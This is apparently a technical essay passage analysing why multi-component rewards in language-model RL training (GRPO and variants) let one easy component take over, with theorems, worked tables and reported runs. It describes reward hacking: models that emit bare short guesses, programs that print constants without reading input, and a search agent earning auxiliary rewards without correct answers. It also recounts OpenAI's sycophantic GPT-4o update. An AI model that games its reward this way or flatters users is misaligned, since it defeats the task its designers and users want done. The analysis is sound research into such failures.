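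The recovery was also uneven across problems. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, 91.5% of the untrained model's answers exceeded 4,000 tokens. Accuracy on AIME fell from 29.8% before training to 23.1% under GRPO and 29.4% under GDPO. On the easier AMC contest problems, it rose from 62.0% to 64.5% under GRPO and 69.0% under GDPO. Qwen3-4B-Instruct also lost accuracy on AIME, falling from 63.7% to 54.6% under GRPO and 56.9% under GDPO. A training curve that averages over all problems can show a recovery while accuracy on problems that need long answers remains below its starting level.

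If pursuing the auxiliary component earns the most total reward on average, more training will not make the optimiser favour the primary one, even if it starts out doing so. Li and colleagues calculated such a case for a policy that could do nothing, pursue the auxiliary component or pursue the primary one. The primary option began with 45% of the probability and the auxiliary option with 5%. The primary option gained at first, but the auxiliary option eventually took over because it earned slightly more on average (1.1 against 1.01 if the two components are simply added).

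The collapse that Yuan and colleagues observed looks more like a case of training getting stuck on a lower-scoring policy. A correct, well-formatted answer of acceptable length earns 3, while the shortcut earns 2. Two other runs started from the same Qwen model but changed the reward weights during training, and both ended with higher average scores on all three components. The run with fixed weights therefore missed a policy that scored higher under its own reward, at least on the benchmark problems.

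The optimiser can escape such a trap only if some correct answers also satisfy the easy components. Suppose seven of the eight responses in a group are shortcuts that earn 2. If the eighth is correct and meets the other two requirements, it earns 3 and receives an advantage of about +2.6. If it is correct but fails both, it earns 1 and receives about −2.6, so training makes that correct answer less likely. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that other components can give a correct answer a negative advantage, assuming that correctness is independent of them.

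So once nearly every response earns the reward for the easy components, training can improve correctness again if some answers are still correct. Several differences between the two experiments made this more likely in Liu and colleagues' runs.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Components | correctness, format, length | correctness, length |
| Wrong answer that earns everything else | 2 out of 3 | 1 out of 2 |
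| Length allowed for full reward | 2,800 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| Generation stops at | 3,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
| Responses per prompt | 8 | 16 |
| Learning rate (size of each update step) | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |

The higher cutoff meant that a response could exceed the length limit and still earn the correctness reward. Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare correct answer. At 5% accuracy, the chance is 34% with eight responses and 56% with sixteen. A smaller learning rate gives the policy less time to move away from long solutions before the length component stops varying. Liu and colleagues also filtered out groups in which every response had the same total reward. Once all responses were short enough, only groups in which correctness varied remained.

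No experiment has changed these settings one at a time, and the models and training problems differed too. Yuan and colleagues did change the learning method while keeping the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and equal weights. Average accuracy ended at 37.5% with GRPO, 52.5% with GDPO and 54.3% with PPO, an older method that compares rewards with a learned prediction instead of a group average. All three results were below the untrained model's 55.9%. Each comes from a single run, but GRPO ended at least 15 points below the other two, which suggests that the learning method had a large effect on how much accuracy the model lost.

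## Can one component take over when every component is sound?

The readability score in the translation experiment was a poor measure, but Li and colleagues argue that one component can take over even when none has such a flaw. They say that individually meaningful components can ruin performance on the primary task if the rule that combines them treats them equally. They support this with a theorem about a simple decision problem and with training runs on five language models. The theorem holds under its assumptions, but it is less clear whether the components in the training runs were sound.

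### The two-component model

The theorem concerns a single prompt and two reward components, primary and auxiliary, each worth 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three actions. The first earns nothing. The second, the *guess*, always earns the auxiliary component, which could be, for example, a reward for brevity. The third is a serious *attempt* at the task, which can fail.

The compatibility η (eta) is the chance that a response earns both components, and it is the same for a guess and an attempt. The primary success rate ρ (rho) is the chance that an attempt earns the primary component when it does not earn both.

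| Outcome | Guess | Attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Both components | η | η |
| Primary only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ |
| Auxiliary only | 1 − η | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

A combination rule f turns the two scores into one reward. The reward is f(1,0) when the primary component scores 1 and the auxiliary component scores 0, and f(0,1) when the scores are reversed. The rule is *symmetric* if these two rewards are equal. A sum with equal weights is symmetric, and so is a rule that returns the higher of the two scores.

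On average, the two actions earn:

- guess: η f(1,1) + (1 − η) f(0,1)
- attempt: η f(1,1) + (1 − η)[ρ f(1,0) + (1 − ρ) f(0,0)]

The first terms cancel, and symmetry allows f(1,0) to replace f(0,1). The guess therefore leads by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)).

This lead exists only because a failed attempt earns nothing, while a guess would have earned something. It disappears only if η or ρ equals 1.

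The theorem assumes that η and ρ are both below 1, that a response with one component earns a higher reward than a response with none, and that adding a further component never lowers the reward. Under any symmetric rule that meets these conditions, GRPO drives the probability of the guess towards 1. This holds for any step size, any group size of at least two, and any starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, including one that strongly favours the attempt.

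Training does not always end at the behaviour with the higher average reward, as the robots that learned to stand still showed. The proof rules out such a trap by comparing advantages. If the other responses in a group stay fixed, a response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises. Given the same luck on joint success, a guess earns at least as much reward as an attempt, and more whenever the attempt fails. A guess therefore has a higher average advantage than an attempt at every point in training.

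The attempt can still become more likely for a while. Actions sampled more often contribute more to each update, so a common attempt can gain probability faster than a rare guess while both displace the action that earns nothing. Once that action is rarely sampled, nearly all samples are attempts or guesses. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the guess then has a positive average advantage and the attempt a negative one.

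The proof uses the average update over all the groups the policy could produce, so even a very rare guess has some influence. In a real run, a guess with a one-in-a-million probability would probably never appear. Li and colleagues simulated sampled groups only for ρ = 1 and η = 0, a case the theorem excludes.

### A case with numbers

Suppose ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, and the designer's true reward is 0.9 times the primary component plus 0.1 times the auxiliary one. An attempt earns the primary component with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 and the auxiliary component with probability 0.1. Its expected true reward is 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.83. The expected true reward of a guess is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

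Training on the two components with equal weights ends with the policy choosing the guess, which gives a true reward of 0.19, although a policy with a true reward of 0.83 was available. When the policy initially favoured the attempt by nine to one, the true reward rose before it fell, and GRPO took 10,235 updates to give the guess 99% of the probability.

With other settings, the takeover is far slower. It took about a million updates when ρ = 0.5, η = 0.8 and the policy started at 19% for the attempt and 1% for the guess. These counts depend on the step size chosen for the calculation, so they do not translate into steps of a language-model run. They do show that a policy can favour the attempt for a very long time under a reward that will eventually lead it to favour the guess.

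The theorem also does not cover graded scores, more than two components, or MO-GRPO, which standardises each component separately. At ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, MO-GRPO selected the guess too. With η raised to 0.2 and the same starting probabilities, it gave the attempt more than 99.9% of the probability after 100,000 updates. But when the guess started at 20% and the attempt at 50%, MO-GRPO selected the guess.

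### What happened to real language models

Li and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, and two Llama 3 models. Within each setting, the runs compared had the same starting model, training data and 500-step budget. The main measure is again pass@4, the share of held-out problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

For mathematics, the Qwen models were trained on hard problems from the Big-Math collection. One auxiliary component was the 200-token brevity score. The other rewarded negative final answers. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so this component imitates a faulty grader.

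In programming, correctness meant passing every test, and the auxiliary component rewarded a short running time. Each of the 3,741 training problems and 185 held-out problems had a human solution that needed at least 10 milliseconds on a large input. The time limit was 60 milliseconds in one setting, which some correct programs could meet, and 3 milliseconds in the other, which no correct program in the held-out evaluation met.

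The table gives pass@4 before training, after training on correctness alone and after training with equal weights.

| Model | Auxiliary component | Untrained | Correctness only | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | under 200 tokens | 14.0% | 48.1% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | under 200 tokens | 7.6% | 63.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | negative answer | 14.0% | 48.1% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | negative answer | 7.6% | 63.4% | 4.1% |
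| Llama-3.2-3B | negative answer | 81.1% | 93.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | negative answer | 87.3% | 92.6% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | under 60 ms | 17.6% | 32.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | under 60 ms | 45.9% | 59.3% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | under 3 ms | 17.6% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | under 3 ms | 45.9% | 59.3% | 10.8% |

The Llama figures come from an easier set of problems, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

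In every row, equal weights ended far below training on correctness alone. In the mathematics runs, the auxiliary scores were close to their maximum. With the brevity reward, both Qwen models' answers averaged nine tokens, compared with 310 to 330 after correctness-only training. In the published examples from both programming settings, the trained model wrote programs that printed a constant without reading the input. When Li and colleagues combined correctness, brevity and negative answers in a single reward, the two Qwen models always gave short, negative answers and were right less than 2% of the time.

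Liu and colleagues explain such losses differently. In a group of two, GRPO gives the better response the same advantage whether it earned one more reward component than the other response or two more. So when the other response earns nothing, a correct, short answer is reinforced no more than a wrong, short one. This cannot be the main cause here, because MO-GRPO preserves the difference and still ended at 21.7% on Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward.

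A tight limit on response length also made the correctness reward unusually hard to earn. In the mathematics runs, the two smaller Qwen models were limited to 512 tokens, and their responses averaged 479 and 497 tokens before training, so many serious attempts must have been cut off. Before training, the 30-billion-parameter model answered 5% of the problems correctly with a limit of 512 tokens and 54% with a limit of 4,096.

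Li and colleagues trained that larger model with the 4,096-token limit, and the results were less uniform. With equal weights on correctness and on staying under 512 tokens, the typical response shrank to nine tokens early in training, then grew again and kept fluctuating. Single-attempt accuracy ended at 57.9%, compared with 70.8% when only correctness was rewarded. With the reward for negative answers, accuracy matched that of the correctness-only run for most of training and then fell to 4.4%.

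Llama-3.1-8B is the most informative exception. With a 128-token brevity reward and equal weights, it learned to reason within the limit, and its accuracy ended between 55% and 62%. Another run combined the components with a more complicated rule, which gives every response the same GRPO advantage as the plain sum when components are scored 0 or 1. That run ended in bare guesses of six to eight tokens, with accuracy between 26% and 29%. The reward rule therefore cannot account for the difference, and chance variation between runs probably does. For this model at least, one run per setting is too few to show that collapse is inevitable.

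### Do equal weights misstate what the designer wants?

In the worked case, the designer values the components at 0.9 and 0.1 but trains with equal weights. A critic can reply that the weights were simply wrong, since the attempt would have earned the higher average reward if the weights had matched the designer's values.

The results for Qwen3-4B show how large the misstatement was. After equal-weight training with the brevity reward, 20.7% of single responses were right and practically all were short. After correctness-only training, 50.3% were right and 19.9% were short. If the designer's values also combine as a weighted sum, the correctness-only policy is better only when a right answer is worth more than 2.7 times as much as a short one. For Qwen3-1.7B the threshold is 4.6. Anyone who wants mathematics problems solved would presumably set the ratio above both thresholds, but equal weights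 set it at 1.

So the critic is right that the weights were wrong, but choosing better ones is harder than the critic implies. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 prevented the takeover in only one of the four mathematics settings with the smaller Qwen models.

The weights also do not explain all of the damage, because nine-token guesses were probably not the best policy even under equal weights. When Li and colleagues rewarded brevity only on correct answers, Qwen3-4B's responses were both right and short 33.2% of the time. A policy that reasoned the same way but stated its best guess just before the 200th token would always earn the brevity reward and would be right about a third of the time. Its total reward would average about 0.67, compared with 0.60 for the guessing policy.

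The Llama-3.1-8B run found a policy of this kind. At least 93% of its responses were short and at least 55% were right, so its average total reward was at least 0.74. The equivalent run, which produced bare guesses, averaged at most 0.65. It had settled on a policy that scored worse on the reward it was trained on, which is the same training trap as the robot that stands still. The two-component model cannot represent this failure because only one of its actions reliably earns the auxiliary component, so it has no option to reason briefly.

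In another run that leads to the same conclusion, Li and colleagues rewarded only responses that were both correct and short, so a wrong guess earned nothing. Qwen3-4B still ended with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 21.9%. Its guesses earned the reward 20.5% of the time, although the model could have reached a policy that earned it 33.2% of the time. The theorem excludes this rule, and credit for wrong answers cannot have caused the collapse. More likely, the model collapsed because long, correct solutions also earned nothing, so the reward did little to preserve them early in training.

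### Is a brevity reward that pays for a guess sound?

The largest losses in the table came from components that no designer would want. The reward for negative answers is a deliberate grading flaw, and the 3-millisecond limit rewards only programs that cannot be correct. These settings show how far an exploitable component can shift a policy, but they are not evidence that sound components do the same. That evidence comes from the brevity reward and the 60-millisecond limit, which are both also synthetic.

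The 60-millisecond limit has its own flaw. The researchers took a program's time to be its longest on any test it ran, but they ran the large-input test only on programs that had passed all the others. A program that failed an early test was therefore timed only on smaller inputs, so the speed component by itself favoured wrong programs.

Whether every equal-weight programming run was a failure is also debatable. On Qwen3-4B, the share of programs that were correct and faster than the human solution rose from 16.4% when only correctness was rewarded to 20.1% with equal weights. A designer who cared only about such programs would have received more of them per attempt, even though the model solved fewer problems overall.

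Whether the brevity score is sound depends on what it is supposed to measure. If the designer wants short solutions, a score that rewards any short text measures the wrong thing. Li and colleagues can answer that correctness has its own component, so the brevity score need not measure it. Every component leaves out some of what the designer wants; a correctness check, for example, does not measure length.

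The second view, that the mistake lies in adding the scores, is more useful. A weighted sum gives the same reward for brevity whatever the other scores are, so no choice of weights can make it reward brevity only in right answers, however accurate the two measures are. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) takes this view when it sorts rewards for fast programs by whether a wrong program can still earn credit for speed. Its rewards all use the same measurements of correctness and speed, and differ only in how they combine them.

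Other research gives mixed support for the idea that rewarding wrong answers for brevity causes the collapse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with a penalty that grew with the length of every answer, right or wrong. On MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 68.0% and average response length fell from 5,553 tokens to 561. All eight of their methods that varied the reward continuously with the length of wrong answers collapsed.

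However, their length penalty could never exceed 0.3, so even the longest right answer earned more than the shortest wrong one. Based on the benchmark figures and excluding a small format component, the average total reward fell from about 0.75 at step 400 to about 0.66 at the end. A falling total does not fit dominant-term exploitation and suggests that the optimisation itself broke down. Of two runs that rewarded brevity only on right answers, one also collapsed, to 59.6%, while the other ended at 84.4%.

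Lee and colleagues also argue that a fixed length cutoff should be safe, because the reward does not vary with length on either side of it. Their runs with such cutoffs were stable, but both smaller Qwen models collapsed under the 200-token reward, which was also a fixed cutoff. Task difficulty may explain the different results. The model that Lee and colleagues trained already solved most of its benchmark problems, which corresponds to a high ρ in the two-component model. A high ρ leaves the guess with only a small lead, so any takeover is slow.

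Rewarding short wrong answers can even make responses longer. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared a length reward for all answers with one for correct answers only. The reward for all answers led to lower accuracy and longer responses. The paper's explanation is that a short wrong answer and a long correct one then earned similar rewards, which weakened the pressure to shorten correct solutions.

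## Why does changing the weights often move the exploit without removing it?

Lowering the dominant component's weight, or raising the weight of the one it displaced, fixes the exploit only if some weighting makes the wanted behaviour score highest and training under that weighting reaches it. Some behaviours do not score highest under any weighting, so raising a weight moves the policy straight from one extreme to the other. Even when the new weights favour the wanted behaviour, GRPO can make a small weight count as much as a large one.

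### Behaviours that no weighting favours

Suppose a designer wants a robot to walk, but it can also stand or sprint. Its speed and the energy it saves are each scored from 0 to 1. The last three columns of this invented table give the total reward when speed has a weight of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and saved energy has the remaining weight.

| Behaviour | Speed | Energy saved | Total at 0.3 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.7 |
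|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Sprint | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Walk | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Walking earns 0.45 whatever the weights are. With a speed weight of w, standing earns 1 − w and sprinting earns w, so at least one of them always earns 0.5 or more. No weighting therefore makes walking the best policy. A designer who finds the robot standing will raise the weight on speed, but standing will remain the best policy until the weight passes 0.5, when sprinting replaces it.

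A better walk can win at some weights. If walking scores (0.6, 0.6), it earns 0.6 under every weighting. It then beats standing when the speed weight w is above 0.4 and sprinting when w is below 0.6, so the optimiser chooses walking between those values. If walking scores (0.52, 0.52), the range shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.52, and a designer who tries only a few weights could easily conclude that no setting works.

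The two scores for standing add up to 1, and so do the two for sprinting. A weighting can select walking only if walking's two scores add up to more than 1. More generally, we can plot every achievable reward profile as a point and draw the convex hull, which is the tightest boundary around the points that has no dents. A weighted sum can single out only behaviours at the corners of that boundary, however sensible the ones inside it are.

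Rejecting the slow walk may be the right result. A robot that stands in half of its episodes and sprints in the other half averages 0.5 on both components, which is better than the slow walk's 0.45 on both. A designer who cares only about those averages should prefer this robot. If the designer still prefers the slow walk, they want each episode to combine some speed with some economy, and no pair of weights can express that.

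Reweighting fixes the reward when the designer's values are a weighted sum and the weights are wrong, an error Pan and colleagues call misweighting. In their example, the true reward combines commute time with acceleration, which matters because of carbon emissions. If the training reward gives acceleration too little weight, restoring the weight corrects the reward completely. They could be sure of this because they wrote the true rewards themselves. A designer who has only a list of components and some bad behaviour has to guess whether a correct set of weights exists.

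They also found that four of their nine flawed rewards produced a sudden change in behaviour as the policy became more capable, though some of the nine had errors other than misweighting. The fact that weights seemed adequate for a small model is therefore weak evidence that they will be adequate for a larger one.

### One weight for easy and hard problems

A language model answers many different prompts under one set of weights, and a weighting that favours the right behaviour on one prompt can favour a guess on another. In the two-component model, with a weight of wP on the primary component and wA on the auxiliary one, attempts and guesses differ only in the cases where a response does not earn both components. An attempt then earns ρ × wP on average and a guess earns wA, so the attempt is the better action only if

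ρ × wP > wA.

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, an attempt at a problem with ρ = 0.5 is worth 0.45 in those cases and a guess is worth 0.1, so attempting is better rewarded. At ρ = 0.05 the attempt is worth 0.045, so guessing is better rewarded. The two are equal at ρ = 1/9, or about 0.11.

The designer could lower the auxiliary weight further, but discouraging guessing on problems that the model solves one time in a hundred takes a ratio of more than 100 to 1. At that ratio, a right, short answer earns less than 1% more than a right, long one, so the reward hardly encourages brevity where the designer wants it. On a problem that the model never solves, any positive auxiliary weight still rewards guessing. Guessing does no harm on that problem, but the same network answers all the others, so the habit could spread to problems that the model can solve.

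The success rate also changes during training. Before training, the two smaller Qwen models that Li and colleagues used were correct on 6.8% and 4.9% of single attempts. After training on correctness alone, they reached 31.0% and 50.3%. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would therefore favour guessing on the average problem at the start of training and attempting it at the end, if training got that far.

### How GRPO can cancel a small weight

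The condition above compares average rewards, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can cancel a weight altogether, as in the earlier example with the format component. Take a group of eight responses in which none is correct and one earns the auxiliary component. The rewards are wA for that response and 0 for the other seven. The mean is wA/8 and the standard deviation is wA × √7/8, so the advantage is

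(7wA/8) / (wA × √7/8) = √7, or about 2.65.

The weight cancels. A response that earns the auxiliary component gets the same push whether the weight is 0.5 or 0.0001.

If the same group also contains one correct response, the weights matter again. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the rewards are 0.9, 0.1 and six zeros. The correct response has an advantage of about 2.63, the one that earns only the auxiliary component has −0.08, and the other six have −0.42 each. The next table gives the advantage of the auxiliary-only response under several weightings, with and without the division.

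| Primary and auxiliary weights | No correct response, GRPO | No correct response, undivided | One correct response, GRPO | One correct response, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.65 | 0.44 | 1.73 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.65 | 0.09 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 2.65 | 0.01 | −0.35 | −0.12 |

Early in the mathematics runs, the great majority of groups probably had no correct response. The untrained Qwen3-4B solved 7.6% of the held-out problems in four attempts. Eight attempts are two sets of four, so they can solve at most twice that share, or 15.2%. On similar problems, at least 85% of groups of eight would therefore have had no correct response, and the weight on correctness had no effect in those groups. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share of groups with no correct response is at least 72%.

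On easy problems, the same cancellation protects the primary component. If seven responses are correct and one earns only the auxiliary component, that response's advantage is −√7 as long as the auxiliary weight is even slightly lower than the correctness weight.

Li and colleagues calculated how these effects combine over a full training run, assuming no response can earn both components. The table gives the largest auxiliary weight, as a fraction of the primary weight, at which the policy ends up attempting the problem.

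| ρ | Without the division | GRPO, starting with 85% attempts and 5% guesses | GRPO, starting with 10% attempts and 60% guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A value of 1 means that any auxiliary weight below the primary one was safe. A value of 0 means that guessing won even when the auxiliary weight was a thousandth of the primary weight, the smallest tested. GRPO therefore tolerates larger auxiliary weights than the comparison of average rewards does when problems are easy, but only much smaller ones when problems are hard. At ρ = 0.2 or below, guessing won at every weight tested, even when the policy began by attempting the problem 85% of the time. These figures come from the average update in a three-action model, so they describe a tendency of the learning rule and do not predict when a real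 run will fail.

Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, removes this cancellation. The advantage of a lone auxiliary success is then proportional to its weight, and the threshold returns to ρ × wP > wA. Lowering the auxiliary weight now always helps, although a fixed weight can still be too large for hard problems.

Li and colleagues did not test that combination. They trained with Dr. GRPO only under equal weights, and correctness collapsed in all four mathematics settings with the smaller Qwen models, as the formula predicts.

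Dropping the division can also damage a component that the designer wants. When Liu and colleagues dropped it in their tool-calling task with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy averaged 29.3% over five runs, against 30.2% with ordinary GRPO, but the share of outputs in the correct format fell from 76.3% to 0%. They attribute this to instability in training. The difference in scale between the rewards may also have contributed, because the correctness score had six times the range of the format score. When correctness did not vary within a group, the division scaled the format signal up to full strength, but without the division it stayed small.

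### What happened when researchers changed the weights

The mathematics runs by Li and colleagues include the most direct test of a small auxiliary weight. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the takeover occurred in three of four settings. The last two columns of this table, calculated from their published rates, show the average total reward at those weights for the policy trained on the weighted reward and for the policy trained on correctness alone.

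| Model | Auxiliary component | pass@4 at 0.9 and 0.1 | pass@4, correctness only | Total reached | Total of the correctness-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | under 200 tokens | 20.2% | 48.1% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | under 200 tokens | 21.3% | 63.4% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | negative answer | 4.0% | 48.1% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | negative answer | 61.6% | 63.4% | 0.45 | 0.46 |

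Under equal weights, the guessing policies had higher total rewards than the policy found by training on correctness alone. Changing the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 reversed that ranking, as a designer would hope, but in the three failed runs training still ended in the exploit.

The wrong weights cannot be the whole explanation, and designers who check only which policy earns the most reward would have approved these weights. The cancellation in GRPO fits the results, since most early groups probably contained no correct answer. But the runs do not isolate its effect, because none used the same weights without the division.

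Li and colleagues also varied the auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 when training Qwen3-1.7B with the negative-answer reward. Every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and single-attempt accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% for training on correctness alone. A smaller weight only delayed this outcome. Based on the published rates, the correctness-only policy earns more total reward whenever the auxiliary weight is below about 0.23, so the sweep covered weights on both sides of that threshold.

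It is less clear why the larger model kept its accuracy with the negative-answer reward but lost it with the brevity reward. It may have learned to solve problems before it produced enough wrong negative answers to learn from. Only 0.5% of its answers were negative before training, and training on correctness raised that to 3.9%, close to the 5% of problems that have a negative answer. The same training raised the share of short responses from 1.1% to 19.9%, so a model that was improving at mathematics would have earned the brevity reward much more often. Each setting was run only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

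Liu and colleagues ran a milder test with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on staying within 4,000 tokens from 1 to 0.25. They repeated the sweep with a length reward that only correct answers could earn. The results below are for GRPO on AIME, where the untrained model had an accuracy of 55.4% and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its responses.

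| Length weight | Over the limit | Accuracy | Over the limit, correct answers only rewarded | Accuracy, correct answers only rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 50.2% | 29.2% | 53.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 51.2% | 38.3% | 55.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 43.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 53.3% | 51.2% | 56.8% |

Halving the weight on the ordinary length reward hardly changed the share of responses that exceeded the limit. Cutting the weight to a quarter more than doubled that share but left it far below the untrained model's. Under GDPO, which applies the weights after standardisation, the share rose from 0.2% to 3.9% over the same range of weights.

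Comparing average rewards shows why changing the weight had so little effect. A response that exceeds the limit loses the length reward, so its average reward is higher only if the extra reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the length weight. This is impossible at a weight of 1. The extra reasoning has to add more than 50 percentage points at a weight of 0.5 and more than 25 at 0.25, and few problems are likely to benefit that much.

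When only correct answers can earn the length reward, a long response has the higher expected reward if its chance of success exceeds that of a short response multiplied by one plus the weight. Suppose a short response to a hard problem succeeds 10% of the time. At a weight of 0.25, a long one needs to succeed more than 12.5% of the time, compared with 35% under the ordinary length reward. This makes the weight a usable control. In the GRPO runs, the share of over-long responses rose steadily as the weight fell, but in the GDPO runs it jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction and then stayed almost level.

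With the ordinary length reward, GRPO did not lower average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks, which was 68.0% before training, 68.3% at a weight of 1 and 68.8% at 0.25. Only AIME showed a clear loss, of five points, and lowering the weight recovered about three of them. A designer who mainly wanted responses of under 4,000 tokens might be satisfied with any of these weights. The sweep is evidence that weights can be a poor control over a trade-off, but it is weaker evidence that they cannot prevent a collapse.

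Li and colleagues also varied the weight on brevity when only correct answers could earn the brevity reward. No run collapsed into bare guesses across a sixteenfold range of weights. Qwen3-1.7B's single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, and the share of short responses stayed between 43% and 62%.

### Does retuning relocate the exploit?

The search agent with the five-component reward is the source of the claim in its strongest form. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the handbook subtitled *What Broke & Why*, argues that changing the weights moves the exploit around and leaves the opening in place. The reward was

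F1 + wg × grounding − wc × cost − wr × redundancy − wa × malformed calls,

where F1 is the overlap between the answer and the reference, and cost rises with the number of searches. Because a wrong answer can still earn the grounding reward and avoid the penalties, Verma concludes that some mixture of good habits will always pay without correctness, whatever the weights.

Each auxiliary component in this reward was there to prevent a particular failure, so lowering its weight could plausibly replace the present exploit with that failure. At step 1,000, when held-out accuracy had fallen, the agent was making about one query per question. A designer might respond by lowering the cost penalty, but that would weaken the only component that discourages excessive searching. Lowering the grounding weight would reduce the reward the agent loses by answering from memory.

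The account infers its claim about retuning from the form of the reward and includes no run with different weights. Its only evidence is one run, which broke down at step 1,302 with very long, cut-off outputs, and again at step 1,416 after Verma doubled the length limit. The second breakdown is reasonable evidence that the original limit was not the cause. The account is also inconsistent about timing. The text dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, but the accompanying figures show that accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000.

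A wrong answer can earn auxiliary rewards under any positive weights, but whether the optimiser pursues them depends on how large they are compared with the expected reward from trying to answer correctly. If grounding can add at most 0.05 and one more search would raise the expected F1 score by 0.3, the best policy is to search, unless the search penalty is large. Judged by average rewards, small enough auxiliary weights could therefore have prevented the exploit for this agent, at least on questions that it had a fair chance of answering. The stronger reason to doubt this repair is that, under GRPO, a small weight can have a large effect on the other questions.

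### When priorities change

An operator may change the weights for reasons unrelated to a failure, such as wanting its robots to save more energy or its assistant to give shorter answers. The invented table shows why a modest change can have an extreme result. If walking scores (0.45, 0.45), lowering the speed weight from 0.55 to 0.45 turns a sprinting robot into a standing one. If walking scores (0.6, 0.6), the same change makes no difference, and the robot stands still only after the weight drops below 0.4. The operator cannot tell from the weights which case applies.

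The result of retraining also depends on where training starts. In Li and colleagues' calculations at ρ = 0.3, an auxiliary weight of up to 0.21 times the primary weight was safe for a policy that mostly attempted the problem, but none of the weights they tried restored the attempts in a policy that mostly guessed. An operator who notices a takeover, corrects the weights and continues training from the current model could therefore see no recovery, although the same weights might have worked from an earlier version. A model that has stopped reasoning also produces few correct solutions for the new weights to reinforce.

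Some systems avoid retraining by giving the policy the reward weights as an extra input. *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how to train a single policy to handle every weighted sum of its reward components, so that an operator can change the priorities during use. Even so, if no weighting favours walking, a policy that has learned the best response to each weighting won't walk at any setting. Near the weighting where standing and sprinting score equally, a small adjustment by the operator can switch the robot from one to the other. Because this happens without a new training run, there is no training curve in which someone might notice the change. Testing the policy at closely spaced settings before deployment would locate these jumps.

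Adding a component changes the priorities even if the existing weights stay the same. Suppose two uncorrelated components have effective weights of 0.3 and 0.2. Their correlations with the advantage are 0.83 and 0.55, by the formula that Ichihara and colleagues proved for large groups. If the designer adds a third uncorrelated component with an effective weight of 0.4, the correlations drop to 0.56 and 0.37, so both original components lose a third of their influence.

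Liu and colleagues provide a mild example from programming. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with GRPO on two components, the share of tests passed and a length reward for fully correct programs, then again with a third component for code that ran without errors. On the CodeContests benchmark, the new component reduced the share of programs with errors from 14.1% to 3.9%, and the pass rate rose from 63.2% to 65.6%. But the share of responses over the length limit rose from 14.2% to 19.3%, and it also rose on two of the other three benchmarks. Dilution could explain the longer responses, although writing code that runs may simply take more tokens.

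The loss can be much larger when the new component is easy to exploit. Li and colleagues added the reward for negative answers to the rewards for correctness and brevity. The optimiser maximised brevity first and negative answers second, and Qwen3-4B's single-attempt accuracy ended at 1.8% instead of 20.7%. Dilution explains only part of this, because the reward for negative answers caused a similar collapse when it was the only auxiliary component.

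The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts or impulses. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

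If that account is right, OpenAI weakened the influence of its main reward by adding a signal based on user ratings. The company also acknowledged that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal may have encouraged sycophancy directly as well as by diluting the main reward. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, and OpenAI published neither the weights nor a run without the new signal. Its explanation is therefore an informed judgement by people who could see the training data, and outsiders cannot check how much each cause contributed.

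## Can weights that adjust during training prevent the takeover?

A fixed weight is hard to choose because the right value differs between problems and changes as the model learns. Some methods therefore calculate the weights from the scores, either by putting all components on a common scale before adding them or by shifting weight between components during training. Both approaches have prevented takeovers in some experiments and failed in others. The scores show how much a component varies and how fast it improves, but not how much it matters to the designer.

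### Standardising each component before adding

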